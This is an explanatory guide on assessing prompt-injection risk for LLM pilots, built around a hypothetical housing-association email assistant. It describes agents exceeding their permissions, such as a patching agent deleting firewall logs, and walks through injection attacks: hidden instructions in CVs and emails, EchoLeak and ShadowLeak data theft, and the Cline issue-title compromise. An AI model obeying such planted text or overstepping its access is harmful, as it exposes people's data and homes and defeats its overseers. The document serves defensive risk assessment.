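# Assessing prompt-hacking risk when piloting LLM applications in an organisation

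## What prompt hacking is and why pilots are exposed to it

Prompt hacking is the use of crafted text to make software built on a large language model (LLM) misbehave. An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue the text it receives; ChatGPT and similar assistants run on one. An LLM application is any software that sends text to an LLM and uses the output, such as a chatbot, a document assistant or an agent (which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal). Organisations now connect these applications to their own mailboxes, records and booking systems, and anyone who can get text to the model has some chance of steering what it does there.

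In a hypothetical example, a housing association with 600 staff and 12,000 tenancies pilots an assistant with 40 of its staff. The assistant reads about 300 tenant emails a day, looks up tenancy records and drafts replies. The association could also let it book repairs of up to £250.

### How an application builds a prompt

Each time the application needs a response, it assembles a single text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The housing assistant's prompt opens with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to follow the repairs policy and never to disclose one tenant's details to another. The housing officer's request for a draft reply comes next, then the tenant's email, then the tenancy record that the software has fetched. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) remarked on how crude this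 is, since developers simply join strings of text end to end. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024), likewise describes the application as combining the user's input with the system prompt and processing the result as one command.

The model receives all this as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It predicts which token is likely to come next, adds it, and predicts again. Nothing in that procedure separates instructions to follow from material to read. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers label the parts of a prompt by source, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer where a passage comes from largely by how it sounds,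 so the labels do not reliably separate those parts.

David C gives the example of a recruitment system. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the system then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate, who has no account on the system, has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter never sees this line, but the model receives it in the same text as the developer's instruction and may well follow it.

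When a model wrongly approves a CV, the result is only a wrong answer on a screen. Many applications also let the model make tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as search records or send an email. The model itself only writes text, but the other software carries out any tool call it writes. If the housing association connects its assistant to the booking system, anyone who can steer what the assistant writes can therefore influence the bookings it makes.

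### The forms of prompt hacking

"Prompt hacking" is an umbrella term. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a paper on a worldwide prompt hacking competition, uses it for both prompt injection and jailbreaking. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also uses it for both but draws a firm distinction between them. Rababah and colleagues also include prompt leaking.

Prompt injection is text that makes an application follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the application. In the housing pilot, only the 40 staff, or somebody using one of their accounts, could do this. In the indirect form, the attacker places the text in content that the application will read, such as a CV, an email or a web page, and needs no access to the application. Any tenant, or anyone else who knows the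 association's email address, could try this. The instructions can also be outside the body of the message. *AI Insights*, a UK government guidance page on prompt risks updated in March 2026, mentions images attached to emails.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid, such as instructions for a crime. A person can do this in a plain chat, with no application and no developer's instructions to override. Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking, and Rababah and colleagues found that earlier surveys conflated the forms of prompt hacking. The confusion matters when an organisation reads a supplier's safety claims, because evidence that a model refuses to write abusive content is little help in judging whether a tenant's email can get a neighbour's phone number into a draft reply.

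*AI Insights* first describes jailbreaking in the usual way, as an attempt to bypass a model's ethical constraints and safety mechanisms, but later describes it as seeking access to the model's "internal workings". The second description is confusing, and few others use the word that way. A jailbreaker wants forbidden output and doesn't need to learn how the model works inside to get it.

Prompt leaking means getting an application to reveal its system prompt. Rababah and colleagues count it as a separate form of prompt hacking because the attacker's goal differs, while *AI Insights* treats it as a type of prompt injection. Both classifications are defensible, since attackers often use injection to extract the prompt; Willison's first post already included examples of this. Rababah and colleagues worry mostly about competitors copying a valuable prompt. A housing association has little to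 lose from such copying. It should worry more if it relies on the system prompt staying secret to keep attackers out, because *AI Insights* warns that defences should not rest on secret knowledge and that exposure of the prompt may undermine them.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Security staff who are new to prompt injection tend to compare it with SQL injection, a flaw that web developers have known about for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A vulnerable website takes whatever a visitor types into a form and pastes it into a database query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database executes it and may reveal or delete its contents. Willison made the same comparison when he proposed the term "prompt injection", and it is a natural one because in both cases something that arrives as data ends up acting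 as an instruction.

David C argues that the parallel with SQL injection does not extend to the fix. Developers fix SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database can only treat that text as a value. This removes the flaw because a database handles commands and values differently. An LLM does not make this distinction, so a fix cannot enforce it.

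Willison first hoped for an equivalent, with instructions in one slot and data in another. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted the two separately, but text injected into the data slot still took effect. Four days after naming the problem, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023, he considered the two-slot fix extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the architecture these models used at the time.

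Researchers have tried other approaches. They build detectors for injection attempts, train models to put the developer's instructions first, and mark outside material so that the model can tell it apart. David C objects that all of these try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not contain one. He accepts that some of them make attacks harder and recommends them for that purpose, but he distrusts any product whose maker claims it stops prompt injection. His argument rests on how present models work and is not a proof, so he says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that developers mitigated SQL injection. An organisation planning a pilot now has to proceed as though he is right, because it has no equivalent of the parameterised query to install.

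He suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy instead. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that unwittingly uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less. In the classic case, a compiler (a program that translates code) on a shared computer had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. A user without that permission told it to save some output under the name of the billing file in the same folder, and the compiler did so, destroying the billing records. Similarly, if a caretaker with a master key works from notes left in a tray, a stranger without a key can get a flat opened by slipping a note into the tray.

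Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whether the person asking is entitled to what they request. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions it is reading. The housing assistant fits this description well. A tenant cannot open a neighbour's record or send out a contractor, but the assistant can open the record and might be able to send the contractor, and it decides what to do from text that includes the tenant's email.

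David C concludes that an organisation should work to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and accept that some risk, called residual risk, will remain after every safeguard is in place. If the system's security cannot tolerate that risk, he writes, the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

### Why pilots are exposed

A prototype is a version that a team builds to find out whether an idea works, without real users or live data. A pilot is a trial with a limited number of real users, usually on real data. Full deployment opens the application to everyone who needs it. For the housing association the three might look like this:

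| | Prototype | Pilot | Full deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The developers | 40 staff | Up to 600 staff |
| Emails | Invented | About 300 real ones a day | Real |
| Records within reach | Invented | Up to 12,000 real tenancies | 12,000 real tenancies |
| Who can plant text | The developers | Anyone who can email the association | Anyone who can email the association |

The pilot has about as few users as the prototype, but in nearly everything that matters to an attacker it resembles full deployment. Limiting the pilot to forty people, under 7% of the staff, does not limit who can write to the assistant. In four working weeks it would read about 6,000 messages from outside, and a single successful attack among them could reach any record the assistant can open.

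Controls tend to arrive late in a pilot. In a May 2026 post reprinted by New Business, the NCSC tells organisations to decide, before they connect an agent to real systems or data, who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. But a pilot team wants to know whether the assistant copes with real tenants' emails, so it connects the mailbox in the first week and leaves the logging and the incident plan until somebody has decided the assistant is worth keeping. Some use starts even less formally. NCSC Ireland's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) tells public bodies to write policies that cover AI tools "already used informally".

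Permissions are the next weak point, because broad access is quicker to set up than narrow access and causes fewer errors in a demonstration. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent. The organisation gives the agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies also cite more ordinary examples, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

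In a survey of IT professionals by the security company SailPoint, 39% said their companies' agents had accessed unintended systems and 33% said agents had accessed inappropriate data, according to the BBC article *How to stop AI agents going rogue*. These results suggest that agents often have more access than anyone meant them to use. However, SailPoint has an interest in such findings, and the answers cover unintended actions whether or not an attacker was involved.

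Restricting an internal tool to staff does not make it safe. *AI Insights* states that internal systems that communicate with generative AI "for almost any reason" are open to attack as well. A login screen keeps strangers from typing into the housing assistant, but it doesn't control what is in the emails the assistant retrieves.

Piloting is still reasonable. The NCSC recommends starting with "tightly bounded pilots", and an organisation is far more likely to notice odd behaviour in a trial with 40 staff than in a launch to 600. However, limiting the number of users does not limit what the assistant reads or can do, so the pilot has to set bounds on those too.

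### Official advice since 2022

In August 2023, eleven months after Willison named prompt injection, the NCSC urged organisations to be cautious about building services on LLMs. David C wrote in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* that the understanding of LLMs was still "in beta", and that organisations should treat them like any beta product, which they might not trust to make transactions for a customer. He described a hypothetical bank assistant that reads a customer's transactions to answer a question about spending, processes text that an attacker has put in a payment reference, and sends the customer's money to the attacker. He thought at the time that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology", and he already advised organisations to design the system so that they could live with the worst outcome of whatever they allowed the application to do.

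In his December 2025 post, he developed the suspicion into a firmer claim, the argument about confusable deputies. He also fears that as organisations embed LLMs in most of their software, they will face a wave of attacks like that of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults spread. If he is right that there is no cure this time, the comparison may be too hopeful, since better defaults could not end this wave in the same way.

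The 2026 advice shifted to agents. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the United States' civilian cyber security agency, announced joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from their underlying LLM. They advise organisations to manage it within their existing cyber security arrangements, keep agents to low-risk tasks and extend access in phases.

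The NCSC followed with interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had authorised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice covers more than prompt hacking, because an agent can exceed its remit without an attacker. The NCSC tells organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, not to rely solely on the model's built-in safeguards, and to make sure they can always halt the agent immediately. It is preparing formal guidance with partners to replace the interim advice.

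Turner explains in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the interim advice is mainly for organisations whose agents will work with significant autonomy. A housing assistant that drafts replies for an officer to check is a borderline case, but it would fall within the advice's main scope if it booked repairs without anyone approving them.

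## Working out who could attack the pilot and what they could do

To limit what prompt hacking can do, an organisation first has to know where an attack could enter and what it could reach from there. The name of the attack helps little, because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database (Natanzi and Tang, 2026, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*). Natanzi and Tang want developers to ask where an attack arises, which trust boundary failed and what the model was authorised to do. A trust boundary is a point where material from people the organisation does not control meets systems it relies on.

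To work out who could attack the pilot and what they could do, the pilot team can make four lists: every source of text that reaches the model and who can write to it, every data store the model can read, every action its output can trigger, and everyone who would gain from abusing any of these.

### Four lists for the housing association

The housing association is an invented example, and so are the details added here. A supplier built the assistant and runs it on another company's model. The tenants' emails come from a shared mailbox, and a housing officer checks and sends each draft reply. If the association also connects the repairs system, the assistant could book jobs of up to £250 without asking anyone. The team's lists might look like this:

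| List | Entries for the housing assistant |
|---|---|
| Text that reaches the model, and who can write it | Emails and attachments (anyone who has the address); officers' requests (40 staff); notes in tenancy records (staff); job notes in the repairs system (contractors); the repairs policy (the association); the system prompt and tool descriptions (the supplier) |
| Data it can read | All 12,000 tenancy records, including phone numbers, rent arrears, key-safe codes and notes about tenants at risk; the shared mailbox; earlier messages in the same session; the system prompt |
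| Actions its output can trigger | Searching records; saving a draft reply; showing text, links and images on an officer's screen; booking a repair, if the association allows it |
| Who would gain | A tenant's violent former partner; a fraudster; a tenant who wants a repair sooner; an officer curious about a neighbour; a contractor who earns money from each job; someone who has broken into the supplier's systems |

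The first list will be too short if it records only the documents that the team meant to provide. Adam Gavish of Google's security team warns in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that attackers can put instructions in any data or tools the model uses, and that this may work without any input from the user. Tools belong on the list because their results go back into the prompt. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies note that a tool can return arbitrary instructions to the model, and that a misleading description can lead an agent to choose the wrong tool. The housing team should also trace each text to the person who first wrote it. If an officer pastes a tenant's email into a tenancy record, the association's own notes then contain an outsider's words.

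For the second list, the team should write down everything the assistant's account can open. The assistant needs only one tenancy record to answer an email, but its account can open all 12,000. NCSC-IE's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), the Irish guidance for public bodies, warns that overly permissive access and uncontrolled document sharing make an AI system more likely to expose sensitive data. A leaked phone number is a nuisance to most tenants, but it could endanger someone who has moved to escape a violent partner.

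The third list should include actions that look harmless, such as drafting a reply. A draft has no effect until an officer sends it, but it is addressed to whoever wrote the email, so if it contains a neighbour's details, sending it could give them to the attacker. The list will go out of date as soon as somebody connects a calendar or another mailbox. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep an inventory of enabled connectors and restrict who can add more.

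People differ in what they can do as well as in what they want. Natanzi and Tang distinguish between attackers who control only content the model later reads, users who can type prompts and watch the responses, suppliers who can tamper with components, and insiders who can reach logs, stored prompts or settings. The former partner can only send emails and wait, while an officer can try a request twenty times and adjust it after each refusal. One person may also combine these positions, for instance a contractor who writes job notes and has a friend in the repairs team.

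In a hypothetical insider example from the Australian centre and its partners, an organisation gives an agent that installs software patches wide permission to change files. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. In their supplier example, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component in a customer-support agent and uses it to reach account management, then billing and refunds. Insiders need not be malicious. NCSC-IE includes unauthorised use of AI tools among insider threats, which could cover an officer who connects the assistant to a personal calendar to save time.

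### The worst outcome

Once the lists are complete, the team can apply a test from David C of the UK's NCSC. He writes that when an LLM can call tools, the impact of prompt injection rises to the worst that could result from "giving an attacker direct access to those tools/APIs". (An API is the interface one program uses to access another.) For this test, the team assumes that the model does whatever the attacker wants and ignores how likely an attack is, though likelihood matters when the organisation scores the risk.

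If the assistant only looks up records and drafts replies, an attacker with the same tools could read every tenancy record and draft replies for an officer to send. The worst outcome might be a fraudster copying the whole register, but it might equally be a violent man learning a single address. Judging harm by the number of records exposed would make the second outcome look trivial.

The repairs system increases both the cost and the danger. The £250 limit applies to each job, so unless the association also limits the number of jobs, one false repair at every tenancy would cost up to £3 million. A booking also sends a contractor to somebody's home. If the pilot team lets software that reads strangers' emails make bookings, and a lock change costs less than £250, an attacker could have the lock on another person's flat changed and, with some further deceit, collect the key.

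### Demonstrations by researchers

The best-known case involving an office assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of a security company, could steal this material by sending one email from any outside address. When an employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email and followed the instructions in it. The employee's browser then sent the data out through a Microsoft service, without the employee clicking on anything.

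The attack could reach anything in Copilot's prompt, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams messages. Restricting Copilot to employees did not prevent the attack, and Ravia knew of no setting or user behaviour that would have. The housing assistant similarly combines outside emails with internal records. This case is also why its list of actions includes "showing text, links and images", since displaying an image can cause a browser to send a request.

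Aim Labs searched for the flaw and reported it privately. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, traces the work from January 2025 to public disclosure on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known exploitation against customers. GCVE's public vulnerability record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), lists the exploitation status as "none". EchoLeak therefore shows that such an attack was possible in a widely used product, but not that criminals were using it. Its severity is also open to judgement, since Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5.

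*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and send them to the attacker's website. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the theft might leave no trace in the user's browser or on the organisation's computers. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no evidence of victims.

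### Attacks on live systems

Attackers did succeed against Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. In December 2025 the company set up an agent to sort incoming reports on GitHub, the site where it publishes its code. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine that processed it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that a report's title alone could carry an injection. The agent's formal permissions were narrow, allowing it only to read the code and write to reports. However, it shared temporary storage with the job that published new versions of the software, and an attacker could use that storage to reach the publishing credentials.

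Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until he published it on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong one, and on 17 February somebody used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the first access to a prompt injection in a report's title, and the AI Incident Database also lists prompt injection as the reported route.

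The altered version was available for about eight hours and installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may be lower. OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no stolen user data, but the damage was small only because the attacker chose a harmless addition. Only after the attack did Cline in effect apply David C's test, concluding that its set-up had been "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the power to run commands.

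The attack on Instagram accounts in spring 2026 affected many more people. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a vulnerability that outsiders exploited in an AI-assisted account recovery system. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a video showed an attacker asking Meta's support assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used it to reset the password. The hackers said the method failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity at login.

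The Maine Attorney General (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and was discovered by Meta on 31 May. Attackers briefly defaced prominent accounts that weekend, including that of the Obama White House, after instructions began circulating on Telegram. SecurityWeek reports that Meta's count could include people who had reset their own passwords, so the true number of victims may be lower.

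It is debatable whether this was prompt hacking. The attacker in the video made a plain request, and The Decoder attributes the breach to a faulty recovery tool that sent reset links to unverified addresses. A model that resisted every injection might still have granted the request, because nothing outside the model checked whether the address belonged to the account's owner. An equivalent attack on the housing association would be a polite email asking the assistant to update a tenant's phone number.

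### How common real attacks are

Nobody has a reliable count of successful attacks. The best evidence covers attempts found on the public web. In April 2026 Google reported that its researchers had searched for common injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. They used a model to classify the intent of each passage, then reviewed the results by hand. Many of the first matches were articles about prompt injection.

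Most of the real injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files, and these were generally crude. Google found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so they could have risen from a very low level. The search also missed most social media and any injection with unusual wording.

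*Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research arm Unit 42, gives a more alarming account. Unit 42 says that attackers are now using indirect injection. It found a scam advert with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, and other pages with instructions for agents to send $5,000 or delete a database. But it grades these cases by the author's apparent intent, and it knew of no confirmed success against an advert checker in use. Google saw similar destructive commands and thought most were experiments or pranks that were unlikely to work. The two companies seem to disagree more about how seriously to take these attacks than about what is on the web. Forcepoint, another security company, published its own examples in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

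Criminals appear to be preparing to do more. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were offering tools, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. Calendar invitations can be particularly useful to attackers because some systems add them to the calendar before the recipient accepts them. Proofpoint called these methods experimental, doubted whether one of the PDF samples would work as intended, and had not seen regular or large-scale use of injection by email. It suspects that criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people still works so well.

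Google, Palo Alto Networks and Proofpoint all sell security products, but their reports at least describe particular pages and tools that others can examine. Survey figures need more caution. A SecurityBrief article about new Proofpoint products warns about prompt injection, then says that 91% of chief information security officers in Singapore had reported a material data loss in the past year. That figure would include losses from causes such as a lost laptop or a misdirected spreadsheet, so it doesn't show how many, if any, involved prompt injection.

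For the housing association, the largest gap in the evidence is email. Google and Unit 42 looked at web pages, and no comparable study counts injections in ordinary organisations' mailboxes. Successful thefts may also go unnoticed, as ShadowLeak suggests, so the small number of known victims is only weak reassurance. The association has no sound basis for estimating the yearly probability of an attack. It does know that anyone can email it, that ready-made attack tools are cheap, and that the former partner could write a malicious email without buying one.

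### Checking the lists against OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

Published catalogues can help a team find the threats it has overlooked in its own lists. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a Top 10 of risks for LLM applications, with prompt injection first, and a separate Top 10 for agentic applications. MITRE, an American research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems. NCSC-IE recommends all three to public bodies.

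The OWASP lists work best as a checklist. For each risk, the team looks for a matching entry in its own lists and, if there is none, either adds one or writes down why the risk does not apply. For example, OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications includes unbounded consumption, which covers attacks that run up an organisation's computing bill. The housing association's lists have no entry for this. A flood of very long emails could cost the association money even if the model followed no instructions in them, so the team should add paid use of the model to its third list. ATLAS is more useful for following an attack from start to finish. The team can use it to consider how an outsider would learn that the association uses an assistant, get text to it and get any data back.

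These catalogues are less helpful when an attack has several steps. Ravia matches EchoLeak to three OWASP entries and argues that the categories need finer divisions, though his company sells a defence against the new category he proposes. Natanzi and Tang do not treat attack names as exclusive categories, because real attacks combine them. The Cline attack required prompt injection, tampering with shared storage and theft of credentials. None of these techniques was new, and a team could have considered each separately without noticing that together they led from a public web form to the publishing credentials. The Australian centre and its partners add that standards for agents are still immature, and that controls designed for people do not always work for agents.

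The team therefore has to trace routes through its own systems, from each source of text to each action, including any storage shared between tasks. In the housing association, one route starts with an email containing no suspicious request. An officer pastes it into the tenancy record. A month later, a colleague asks the assistant to deal with a dripping tap at the same address. The assistant reads the record and also books a lock change.

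## Deciding whether the task is suitable for a pilot

Once the housing association knows what an attacker could do with its assistant, it has to decide whether the task is worth the risk. One way is to ask whether it could accept the worst outcome. Another is to score the risk by how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. The association should do both, because scores let it rank risks but can hide how bad the worst outcome would be.

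### Asking whether the worst outcome is tolerable

David C asks whether the organisation can tolerate the residual risk. The risk owner, the named person who accepts that risk on the organisation's behalf, should answer this question, and cannot do so by relying on a supplier's promise that its filter will handle prompt injection.

If the assistant can send replies and book repairs, the worst outcome is the fraudulent lock change. This could lead to an assault, which cancelling the repair would not undo, so the association should refuse this version.

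The drafting version is harder to judge. An officer reads every draft, but a busy officer may still send one that contains a neighbour's address. The association could put this right for most tenants with an apology and perhaps compensation, but not for a tenant hiding from a violent former partner. It could accept the drafting task if it gave the assistant no access to such tenants' records.

The test ignores likelihood, so applying it strictly would rule out almost any software that handles sensitive records. It would also rule out letting officers handle them, since a persuasive caller can already trick an officer into giving out an address. Comparing the assistant with current practice is useful but not sufficient, because an email that tricks the assistant may work again for the next tenant's record, whereas a caller has to deceive one officer at a time.

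### How OWASP scores a risk

The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology was designed for conventional applications. It starts from the formula "Risk = Likelihood * Impact", but in practice the assessor averages the likelihood scores and the impact scores separately, then looks up the overall risk in a table.

Likelihood has eight factors. Four describe the attackers' skill, their motive, the access or resources they need, and the size of their group. The other four describe how easy the weakness is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how widely known it is, and how likely the organisation is to detect an attack. Each factor has a short list of options with scores between 0 and 9. For motive, the options are low or no reward (1), possible reward (4) and high reward (9). The assessor averages the eight scores, and likelihood is low if the average is below 3, medium if it is from 3 to below 6, and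 high if it is 6 or more.

Impact also has eight factors, in two groups. Technical impact covers loss of confidentiality, integrity, availability and accountability. Business impact covers financial damage, reputation, non-compliance and privacy. OWASP tells assessors to use the business score if they have good information about the business, and the technical score otherwise. The two scores can differ widely. In OWASP's example, an attack that discloses all the data scores 7.25 for technical impact but only 2.25 for business impact, and the overall severity is low because the business score is used.

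The assessor then combines the two levels:

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High impact | Medium | High | Critical |
| Medium impact | Low | Medium | High |
| Low impact | Note | Low | Medium |

*Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to a hypothetical LLM assistant that answers questions from university students and staff. The attacker is a student with an account. The assistant's filter compares each prompt with past attacks but misses variations on them, and nobody reviews the logs as they come in. The eight likelihood scores for prompt injection average 6.75, which is high. Technical impact averages 3 and business impact 6. The researchers averaged these to get 4.5, a medium impact, and rated the overall risk high.

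The researchers had scored the business impact, so under OWASP's rule they should have used that score alone. It was 6, which counts as high and makes the overall risk critical rather than high. They also gave 5 points for the disclosure of "extensive critical data", for which OWASP's list gives 7. That discrepancy doesn't affect the final rating, but the choice of average does, and a reader who saw only the rating "high" would not know about that choice.

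### Scoring the housing assistant twice

The table below gives illustrative scores for the risk that an outsider's email makes the assistant misuse another tenant's record or home. For the drafting version, we assume that the association has switched off images and links in drafts, so data can leave only in a reply that an officer sends.

| Factor | Drafts only | Sends and books | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
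| Skill | 3 | 3 | Plain English may be enough |
| Motive | 9 | 9 | A tenant's address is worth a lot to some people |
| Opportunity | 9 | 9 | Anyone can send an email |
| Size of group | 9 | 9 | Anonymous internet users |
| Ease of discovery | 7 | 7 | An outsider can test by sending emails |
| Ease of exploit | 3 | 5 | A draft also has to get past an officer |
| Awareness | 9 | 9 | Prompt injection is public knowledge |
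| Detection | 3 | 8 | Officers read drafts; nobody reviews sent replies in time |
| **Likelihood** | **52 ÷ 8 = 6.5** | **59 ÷ 8 = 7.375** | High in both |
| Financial damage | 3 | 7 | False repairs could cost up to £3 million |
| Reputation | 5 | 9 | Loss of goodwill, or lasting damage to the association's name |
| Non-compliance | 5 | 7 | A clear violation, or a high-profile one |
| Privacy | 3 | 7 | One person's details, or thousands |
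| **Business impact** | **16 ÷ 4 = 4.0** | **30 ÷ 4 = 7.5** | Medium, then high |
| **Severity** | **High** | **Critical** | |

Removing the officer's check changes the rating because the impact moves from medium to high. The likelihood score also rises, but it was already high. If the assistant could send replies but not book repairs, financial damage might fall from 7 to 3, but the impact would still be high, at an average of 6.5. On these scores, the officer's check on outgoing replies matters more than the £250 limit.

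### What the scores can hide

Without a count of real attacks by email, the likelihood scores are guesses, and 6.5 is not a probability. The drafting version's rating also depends heavily on the score for the attackers' motive. If the assessor lowers that score from 9 to 4, the likelihood falls to 47 ÷ 8 = 5.875, which is medium, and the severity drops from high to medium. With the same change, the sending and booking version has a likelihood of 6.75 and its severity stays critical. Before presenting a rating, an assessor should try such changes and report which ones alter it.

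The skill factor is particularly awkward because OWASP gives more points to more skilled attackers. An attack that an unskilled person can carry out in plain English therefore gets a lower likelihood score, although it should worry the association more. OWASP acknowledges years of debate over this factor and refers readers to more mature methods, including NIST 800-30 from the US standards institute.

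Averaging causes a worse problem, because it can hide a severe harm. None of the standard impact factors covers physical injury, and the privacy factor gives only 3 points when a single person's data leaks, even if that person is in hiding. OWASP lets organisations add factors, and suggests loss of life for military systems. If the association added physical harm and gave it the maximum score of 9 because a tenant could die, the drafting version's impact would be 25 ÷ 5 = 5.0, which is still medium.

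OWASP also allows assessors to weight the factors, but physical harm would need about 2.7 times the weight of each other factor to lift the average to 6. It is simpler to decide in advance that a 9 for physical harm makes the whole impact high, whatever the average. OWASP permits this, because it lets assessors estimate the impact from the factors without averaging them. Under this rule, the drafting version is also critical for as long as the assistant can open the records of tenants at risk, so the score agrees with the worst-case test.

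### The agencies' rule for agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies are stricter, writing in their May 2026 guidance that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

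For the housing association, a simpler alternative might be an online form on which tenants pick a fault from a list. Ordinary software could then offer an appointment without a model reading a stranger's message. Standard templates might cover many of the other replies. The assistant would handle only the emails that fit neither, and there might be too few of them to justify a pilot.

The two versions of the assistant differ clearly in how easily their mistakes can be reversed. An officer can delete a bad draft, but nobody can recall an address once its recipient has read it. The association can change a lock back, but somebody may have used the key by then.

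It is less clear how the rule applies to the drafting version. The agencies define agents by their autonomy and their pursuit of loosely specified goals, and an assistant that only drafts replies for an officer barely fits that definition. If it counts, a strict reading would forbid the pilot, because the tenancy records are clearly sensitive. The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they set no threshold for "low-risk". They also recommend human approval and short-lived credentials for high-impact actions. These controls would be unnecessary if every organisation kept to low-risk tasks, so the agencies seem to expect that some will go further than they advise.

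### Whether the rule is too strict

A critic could argue that newer models resist more attacks, so a rule written for today's agents will soon be out of date. The agencies partly accept this, since they tie their caution to the current state of security practice. The critic could add that an organisation need not rely on the model's own resistance, because it can add filters, monitoring and human checks. The agencies also recommend overlapping layers of this kind.

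Better models and filters make a successful attack less likely but, as Pankajakshan and colleagues point out, they don't reduce its impact. An attacker can also keep trying. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and the attempts are independent, somebody who sends a hundred emails has a 63% chance of at least one success. Safeguards that limit what the assistant can reach or do reduce the impact as well. Enough of them can make a risky task low-risk, and the rule already permits low-risk tasks.

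A stronger objection is that staff who are refused an approved tool will use an unapproved one. NCSC-IE surveyed Irish public bodies and found that half of those responding gave only some of their users access to cloud-based LLMs. It considers this sensible caution in some cases, but in others a gap that increases "shadow AI", the use of tools the organisation has not approved. Respondents also named ungoverned use as a current concern. The survey does not show that strict rules cause such use, or how much data organisations lose through it, but an officer with a backlog of emails could plausibly be tempted to use a free chatbot on their phone.

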